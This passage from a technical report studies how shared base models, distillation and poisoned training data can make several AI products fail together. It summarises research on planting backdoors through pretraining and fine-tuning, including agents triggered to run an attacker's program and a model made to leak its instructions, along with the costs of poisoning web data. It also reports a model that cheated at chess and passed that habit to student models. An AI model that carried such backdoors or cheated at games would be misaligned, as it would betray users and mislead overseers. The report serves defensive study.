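The most common library tag in the same data is "transformers", Hugging Face's library for training and running models. This suggests that a bug in transformers could affect very many developers. But the tag indicates which library a model works with, not what a company uses to serve it to customers. A company might fine-tune a model with transformers, then copy it to its own servers and run it with vLLM, and Hugging Face would have no record of the switch.

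Many users also depend on groups that repackage other developers' models in formats that run more efficiently or work with particular programs. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A fault in a group's conversion software could damage models from several unrelated developers, even if the original weights were sound. Lambert and Brand leave many repackaged models out of their derivative counts, which is sensible for measuring the popularity of base models, but their counts therefore do not show this dependency.

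### Distillation as hidden ancestry

A model can also inherit skills and mistakes from another model without using its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. Hugging Face's parent tags have categories for fine-tuning, merging and quantization but not for distillation.

Some developers do disclose that they trained a model on another model's output. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on answers from its own R1 model, and by May 2026 it had been downloaded 24.7 million times. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes other published cases. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen2.5 model.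 Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through undisclosed distillation since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba used OpenAI's GPT-5.

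If this is true, models from competing companies share teachers that don't appear in their family trees. A customer who chose Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as backups for each other could find that both had learned the same wrong answer from GPT-5. Shared teachers might also explain nearly identical errors in two vendors' models.

The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li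 also object that the advisory gave no evidence.

Either the dates or the list of models in the advisory must be wrong. It dates DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The published cases are better evidence that distillation happens, but they involve much less data.

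The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate and how much Chinese developers owe to it. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too. If so, some models from each country are derived from the other's in ways that customers can't see. The ministry's defence is therefore hardly more reassuring than the accusation to a customer looking for independent models.

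The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. If those answers ended up in Qwen's training data, they could degrade the American products that run on Qwen, creating a new shared cause of failure.

### Inferring a model's parents

When a developer does not name a model's parent, researchers can look for it by comparing how models respond to the same prompts. Most earlier methods pick the most similar candidate or apply a fixed similarity threshold. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, 2026) point out that these methods do not control their error rate and can miss a second ancestor.

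Their own method lists a target model's likely ancestors. It measures how much the target's responses differ from each candidate's, comparing either the next token or the meaning of the whole response. It then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. It shuffles the difference scores among the candidates 1,000 times and checks how often the shuffled data produce an equally close match. If this happens in at most 5% of shuffles, the candidate goes on the list and the test is repeated with the remaining candidates. The process ends when the closest remaining candidate fails the test.

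Qiu and colleagues built their tests from 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When 50 candidates included a model's two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases. It listed 2.1 models on average, so it seldom added an unrelated one.

These results make the method useful for screening, but the test was easier than many real searches. All the derivatives had declared parents, and their developers had no reason to disguise them. The other candidates were unrelated models chosen at random, whereas a real pool might include the target's siblings, which could look as similar as its parent. The method also cannot find a parent that is not among the candidates. Qiu and colleagues did not test for distillation, which might make a student resemble its teacher only on the topics the student was trained on.

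A customer with two filters would have to test both. If each test finds every ancestor 96% of the time, and the tests fail independently, both succeed about 92% of the time. Guard models may be harder to trace than chat assistants, because a filter that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the method little to compare.

### Shared parts and joint failures

Even with a complete list of shared parts, an analyst would not know how often products fail together. Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives, for example, is not a beta factor (the fraction of failures that have a shared cause). Two filters built on the same Qwen model could have a beta factor close to zero if nearly all their misses came from their separate fine-tuning, or close to one if nearly all came from gaps in the base model, and the surveys would not distinguish these cases.

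An analyst who looked only at which filters share a base model could wrongly predict which ones will fail together. On Wu and colleagues' disguised prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B did much worse than YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which has the same base model, and about as badly as NemotronGuard, which is unrelated.

Surveys of shared components are useful for deciding what to test. If a survey shows that two filters share a base model, a tester can start with the languages and topics that the model handles badly, and count how often both filters miss the same request. If the filters share only an inference library, the tester can start instead with malformed requests that might crash it.

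## Experiments with poisoned training data

Researchers study the danger of planted web text by poisoning a model, which means adding content to its training data to make it misbehave. In most of these experiments they plant a backdoor, because its effect is easy to measure. They add the backdoor's trigger to some prompts and compare the model's answers with and without it.

### From a web page to several corpora

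Planted text can affect a model only if it gets through several steps. A crawler must copy the page, a program must extract the text, the developer's filters must keep it, and deduplication must not delete it as a copy. The model must then learn from the text and retain what it learned through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would be lost before training. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and inserted their comments into stored copies to avoid disturbing real websites. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

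| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites keep the page | 28.8% |
| The English-language filter keeps the page | 40.4% |
| The quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference, probably because the tool compared whole pages and the same comment can appear under many different articles. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% rate may be too high, since some websites block automated comments in ways that don't show in a stored copy.

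Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, which look like ordinary opinion.

Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora. Their filters keep different pages, but two models can learn the same backdoor from different pages. Suppose someone plants text on 400,000 pages, and one developer's pipeline keeps 0.13% of them while a rival's keeps 0.07%. About 520 pages reach the first corpus and 280 reach the second. Either number could be enough to create the backdoor, even if no page reaches both corpora. Different filters prevent both models from learning it only if one of the filters rejects nearly all text of that kind. Graf and colleagues tested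 only Dolma 3's filters, so it is unclear how much the share of planted pages that gets through varies between developers.

### Public datasets that outsiders could alter

Hundreds of earlier papers assumed that an attacker could change the training data, without examining how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presented two cheap ways to do it.

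One poisoning attack affects image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, so if a domain expires, whoever buys it decides what later users receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. To find out how many users this would affect, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

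The researchers also trained an image model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

The other weakness was in Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers download instead of crawling the live site. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a false edit to be copied into the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

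Carlini and colleagues found no sign of a real attack in the two image datasets they checked. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets came with cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a picture. They also added a hash check to the downloading tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests. They notified Wikipedia and suggested that it copy articles in random order or give editors time to correct a snapshot before releasing it.

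Hashes also reject pictures that someone has merely resized or re-encoded. Of the 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes at all. Hashes also cannot detect text that was already poisoned when the crawler first copied it, which is how poison would enter a corpus built from Common Crawl.

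### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, regardless of how much training data it has. Researchers had previously described attacks by the share of the training data they required, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of a large corpus is an enormous amount of text.

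Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scaled the data with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times. The documents linked a trigger phrase to random text, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose this low-stakes behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

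The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor just as well and at a similar stage of training.

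The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the corpus shrinks as the corpus grows:

| Corpus size (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (extrapolation) | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

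A fixed count matters even more when several developers draw on one source. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the same 250 documents can compromise both the model trained on the 12-billion-token corpus and the one trained on the 260-billion-token corpus. If success depended on their share of the training data, an attack just large enough for the smaller corpus would be 22 times too small for the larger one and would compromise only the model trained on less data. A larger corpus also takes in more of the web, which makes it more likely to contain the poisoned documents.

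Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples they needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

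The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on how the model was trained. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model's weights. Raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to 16 times its lowest setting reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. The number may therefore differ between developers, even though it stays nearly constant as a dataset grows.

Souly and colleagues did not claim that 250 documents would compromise a commercial assistant. They had not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading models.

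A fixed count also does not explain general damage to a model's quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training data and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that

Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *C* and *a* change with the size of the model and the length of training. In a simple theory, *a* would be 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that have a large influence on training.

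To make several models worse in general, an attacker would therefore have to corrupt a sizeable share of every corpus, and ordinary quality tests could reveal the damage. A backdoor takes far less text and stays hidden until someone uses the trigger.

### Survival through post-training

Souly and colleagues made a first attempt to remove their backdoors by training the models further on German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the language switch in Pythia and reduced its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to oppose.

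Earlier results were mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that backdoors making models produce gibberish survived post-training, while those making models obey harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning.

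The strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the training data. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through text commands. This post-training included example answers, human preferences and rewards for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from an attacker's server.

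When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. On a single attempt, the largest agent issued the command about half the time. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent issued it at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal evaluation would not have exposed them.

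These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to cause more dangerous behaviour. With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked after post-training in any model Hu and colleagues tested. Their documents were also much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. Their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison with Souly and colleagues' 250. In that test, the largest model produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts in one evaluation, and the smaller models produced it on almost none.

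Hu and colleagues' results do not show that this behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned documents either. With a rare-string trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate after post-training was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, although each larger model had a larger corpus. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

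Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean conversations removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest base model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points for the largest model and 7.4 points for the smallest.

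The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted questions with biased answers, which teach a habit that clean conversations can easily overwrite. Hu and colleagues had their best results with documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. When they planted sample conversations instead, the success rate with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Clean post-training also never includes the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the planted fact. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot rely on post-training to remove poison.

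### Filters and other defences

Searching a corpus for a trigger or a harmful output will not find every backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens and made models associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. The method was meant to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data. It requires knowing the model's architecture and tokenizer, and the researchers tested only whether the secret response ranked among the model's most likely next tokens, which is a much weaker effect than a harmful action.

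Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the articles above them and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they did not test either measure. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in their sample, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect many developers at once.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can work whatever the trigger is. But if the checker is a language model trained on the same poisoned pages, it might have learned that the command is normal. A fixed list of permitted commands does not have this weakness.

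### One poisoned source, several models

No published experiment seems to have trained several separately designed models on one poisoned source and measured how often the same trigger activates all of them. Souly and colleagues trained many models on similar poison, but they used one team's methods and added the poison after any filtering. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that poison made with one model also works on another with different random starting weights, but both models used the same training recipe.

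In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4b on the same poisoned data. In each of its 600 examples, a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete one from an 1838 book. Trained on these alone, the models wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of their answers to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users received current bird names, raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma. The rate stayed low for other users.

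Adding clean data made the backdoor stronger, although clean data is usually expected to dilute poison. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training only on the poison leaves open whether the old style is tied to Michael or to questions about birds, and that the clean examples rule out the birds. A developer who tested the poisoned examples separately could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once those examples are mixed with other data. The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison, since Gemma's rate was only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600.

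Clarke and colleagues did not report how often both models activated on the same prompt, but the models' separate rates imply a minimum. If Qwen activates on 71.9% of prompts from Michael and Gemma on 77.3%, both must activate on at least 49.2% of them, because the rates add up to 149.2%. If one request in 1,000 comes from Michael and neither model activates for anyone else, multiplying the models' overall rates would predict a joint activation once in 1.8 million requests. The true rate would be at least once in about 2,030, almost 900 times higher.

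Separately designed products might overlap much less. Even in Hu and colleagues' experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model had success rates between 24% and 84%, though they differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Commercial developers also differ in their filters, tokenizers, learning rates and post-training.

In a direct test, researchers would plant a harmless marker in a stored copy of a web crawl, filter that copy with the published tools for Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb, and train a model on each filtered version. Different teams would post-train the models, and the researchers would then send the same prompts to all three. Hu and colleagues pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters in four and a half days on 16 GPUs, so pretraining three such models on the same machines would take about two weeks.

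## Experiments on flaws that fine-tuned models inherit from a base model

A poisoned corpus directly affects only the developers who train on it. Most companies instead fine-tune another developer's base model, so they inherit any flaw in its weights regardless of the data they fine-tune it on. How much of the flaw reaches their customers depends on what fine-tuning changes.

### What fine-tuning changes

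Fine-tuning often changes most of a base model's weights very little. *TopoTuner* (2026) reports on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on school maths problems with every parameter free to change. Only 15% of the parameters in Qwen3-8B moved by more than one millionth, compared with 28% in Llama 3.1-8B and 31% in Mistral-7B. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports shifts of around 3 parts in 100,000 in two models with 120 billion parameters. The two models' benchmark scores improved by different amounts despite these similar shifts, so the size of a shift alone does not determine its effect.

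A fine-tuned model is so similar to its base model that developers can save space by storing only the difference. The method in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) reduces the chat version of Llama 3.1-8B to about 3 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of a full copy.

The new training data also limits which flaws fine-tuning corrects. If the examples are all maths problems, none of them corrects the model's response to a hidden trigger or its poor grasp of a language. These flaws can still weaken as a side effect, because they depend partly on the same weights as the model's mathematical ability.

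Many companies fine-tune with adapters, which leave the original weights frozen. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix *W*, and the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536 adjustable weights, or 0.4% as many, because *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows. *NormTune* (2026) found that even adapters of rank 256 changed a model much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in its early layers. An adapter can still override a flaw in *W*, but only if the flaw causes errors on the training data.

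### Backdoors after fine-tuning

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well backdoors in one base model survive when the model is fine-tuned for different purposes. The experiments used BERT, an older Google model that developers often fine-tune to classify text. The backdoors came from two published attacks, NeuBA and POR, which work without the attacker knowing what the model will later be used for. Zhao and colleagues planted six triggers in each backdoored model, fine-tuned it on nine tasks with clean data, and measured how often a trigger produced the attacker's chosen label.

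| Fine-tuning task | No backdoor | NeuBA | POR, first version | POR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 9% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Spam emails (Enron) | under 1% | 31% | 59% | 35% |
| News topics (AG News) | 6% | 35% | 78% | 91% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 31% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 11% | 45% | 90% | 91% |

A model with no backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake, so the first column of figures is the baseline. On film reviews, the NeuBA backdoor had almost vanished, while both versions of POR still worked nearly every time. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on more than the task. The results for spam and offensive posts matter most for safeguards, because those two models are simple filters.

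Two filters with the same backdoor may respond to a trigger in opposite ways. An attacker who does not know what task the base model will be fine-tuned for cannot choose which label a trigger will produce, and so plants several triggers in the hope of reaching several labels. Suppose each trigger independently has an even chance of making each filter allow or block a text. A given trigger then makes both filters allow the text with probability 1/4. At least one of six triggers does so with probability 1 − (3/4)<sup>6</sup>, or 82%, though the attacker would still have to find out which one.

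Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in models that write text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its developer's confidential instructions in up to 100% of tests. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, and the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so a company that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

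Even a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened can make two models fail together far more often than their ordinary failure rates suggest. Suppose two filters are fine-tuned from the same backdoored base model, and the backdoor still works in each on 40% of prompts with the trigger. Both filters fail on 16% of those prompts if the backdoor works independently in each, and on 40% if it works on the same prompts in both. An analyst who knew only that each filter misses 1% of ordinary attacks would have multiplied the two rates and predicted that both fail on 0.01%.

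### Why some backdoors last and others fade

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of backdoor in Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, but a trigger made them apologise and refuse to answer. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the models first on clean reviews, and then on programming and maths problems with some clean reviews mixed in. After both rounds, backdoors from ordinary poisoning kept less than 30% of their original success rate, while those the researchers had designed to last kept at least 99%.

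The explanation that Cui and colleagues propose concerns the direction of each training step. Let *g*<sub>c</sub> be the gradient of the model's error on clean examples, which shows how that error changes with each weight. Let *g*<sub>b</sub> be the corresponding gradient for the backdoor, whose error is low when the trigger works. A small training step on clean examples, with learning rate η, changes the backdoor's error by about

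−η *g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>.

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular, and gradually removes it if they point in opposite directions.

Cui and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A lasting backdoor scored 0.60 and still worked every time after training on clean reviews, while an ordinary one scored 0.20 and its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Since 0.20 is positive, the formula alone would predict that the ordinary backdoor also grows stronger. But the formula holds only for very small steps, and the bound that Cui and colleagues derive includes another term, which grows with the square of the total change in the weights. They also measured the similarity only in the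 model's last layer.

Methods that preserve a model's skills can also preserve its backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left out the clean reviews in the second round, the lasting backdoor's success rate in the largest Qwen model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Mixing clean reviews back in raised the accuracy to 88% and the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Freezing part of the model also kept the success rate at 100%. This is a problem for companies, which choose a base model for its skills and try to keep them.

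A backdoor that seems to be gone can return. One of the less durable backdoors in the same model worked 4% of the time after the first round and 17% after the second, although both rounds used only clean data. A company that tests a model once and then keeps updating it could miss the backdoor's return.

Some developers plant triggers because they last. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used triggers for harmless purposes, such as making a model name its maker when given a secret phrase. They report that the triggers resisted tampering in models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Such a trigger could help a customer discover that two products share a base model.

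The persistence results may not hold for the leading models, which are much larger. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and none of the models in *MetaBackdoor* has more than 12 billion. Researchers had also planted the flaws and knew how to measure them. An accidental gap, such as a language missing from the pretraining data, has no trigger, and fine-tuning will do little to fill it unless someone notices and adds text in that language. The experiments also covered only models adapted by further training, whereas many derivatives are quantized versions, which might keep even more of a flaw.

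Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that inputs crafted against a public base model can work against models fine-tuned from it.

### Subliminal learning

Models with a common base can also pass traits to each other through training data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model from the same base on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too.

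Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical argument that Cloud and colleagues gave, which relies on shared starting weights. A simplified version runs as follows. Suppose that fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. On any prompt, its output then differs from the base model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. The student still has the base model's weights, so it has the same *J*. One step of training to copy the teacher's output, with squared error as the measure, moves the student's weights by about η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

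*d* · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|<sup>2</sup>,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, even if every prompt is about numbers. A student with a different base has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers a single small step and does not say how much of a trait will transfer.

It also does not apply directly to the owl experiment, because a prompt does not change the teacher's weights. To explain that case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt about loving an animal shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the behaviour. Preferences for some animals, such as raccoons, did not transfer, and adding the corresponding shift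 to the base model did not change its preferences either. Different models represent the same idea with different directions in their internal activity, which could explain why transfer between them is weak.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether sharing a base model affects what a student model learns from its teacher. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same Qwen base improved from 27% to 44% accuracy at counting letters, and to 60% when they limited the adapters to certain layers. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a Nemotron model trained on answers from an unmodified Qwen. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 81%, so it was capable of learning the task.

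A student model can also pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its base model. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on lists of numbers that the teachers generated. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal in those cases.

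| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The first row applies to two products made from one base model. The other rows cover models that developers pretrained separately, and transfer between them occurred but was usually slight.

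When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on its text, sharing a base model increased the transfer of the teacher's preference much less consistently. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built on the student's own base did. Developers who distil open models often use these probabilities, so choosing a teacher from another family may protect them less than the text experiments suggest.

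### Hidden transfer of skills and backdoors

Early experiments on subliminal learning dealt mostly with simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues found that more complex behaviour transfers between models with the same base, though often weakly.

In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which the student could not have seen during pretraining. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities for word lists and answers to unrelated questions explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

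They also gave teachers a backdoor that made them answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers did so 95.5% of the time. Three students trained on the teachers' number lists, again with next-token probabilities, did so 23.5% of the time on average (range 15% to 39%). The students never answered in French when the name was a man's. A student that learned from text alone needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and its rate reached 17% before dropping to 8.5%.

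This training data contained no names and no French, so searching it would not have revealed the backdoor. However, the transfer from text was so inefficient that its importance for commercial products is unclear. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

In the strongest result, a teacher model that cheated at chess passed the habit on to student models trained on lists of numbers it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Unlike the random network, the original model already cheated occasionally, so subliminal learning may be better at strengthening an existing flaw than at creating a new one.

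The choice of fine-tuning method can make an even larger difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes student models trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, but 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter. Penalties that keep a model close to its base also increased the transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple changes to the model, and that a general preference for cats is a simple change that fits the teacher's numbers. Full fine-tuning can still transfer preferences, as it did in some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, and might do so more strongly with much more data.

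A company that uses one Qwen model to write training data for another is therefore more exposed to hidden transfer than one that uses models from different families. Chinese developers' alleged distillation of GPT-5 probably carries less of this risk because their models had different bases, though these models could still learn mistakes that appear in GPT-5's outputs.

### Guard models and the models they check

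Developers typically make a guard model by fine-tuning an open language model on examples of attacks, according to the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Many model families therefore include both assistants and the guards that check them. The examples below come from *AprielGuard* (2025), *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which describe widely used guards.

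| Guard model | Base | Chat assistants from the same family |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3 Instruct |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | Qwen3 |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 |
| WildGuard and MD-Judge | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B Instruct |
| Prompt Guard 2 | mDeBERTa | None |

A company that uses Llama Guard 2 to filter a Llama 3 assistant relies on one model family for both the assistant's refusals and the filter. Parts from the same supplier can still come from different model families. Meta makes both Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, but it built Prompt Guard on mDeBERTa, a small Microsoft model that has little in common with Llama.

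Guards can also inherit mistakes from other guards. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 to train smaller filters that can run on ordinary processors. These filters may learn Llama Guard 3's mistakes even if they are built on a different base model, so a company that used one to back up Llama Guard 3 could get less protection than it expects.

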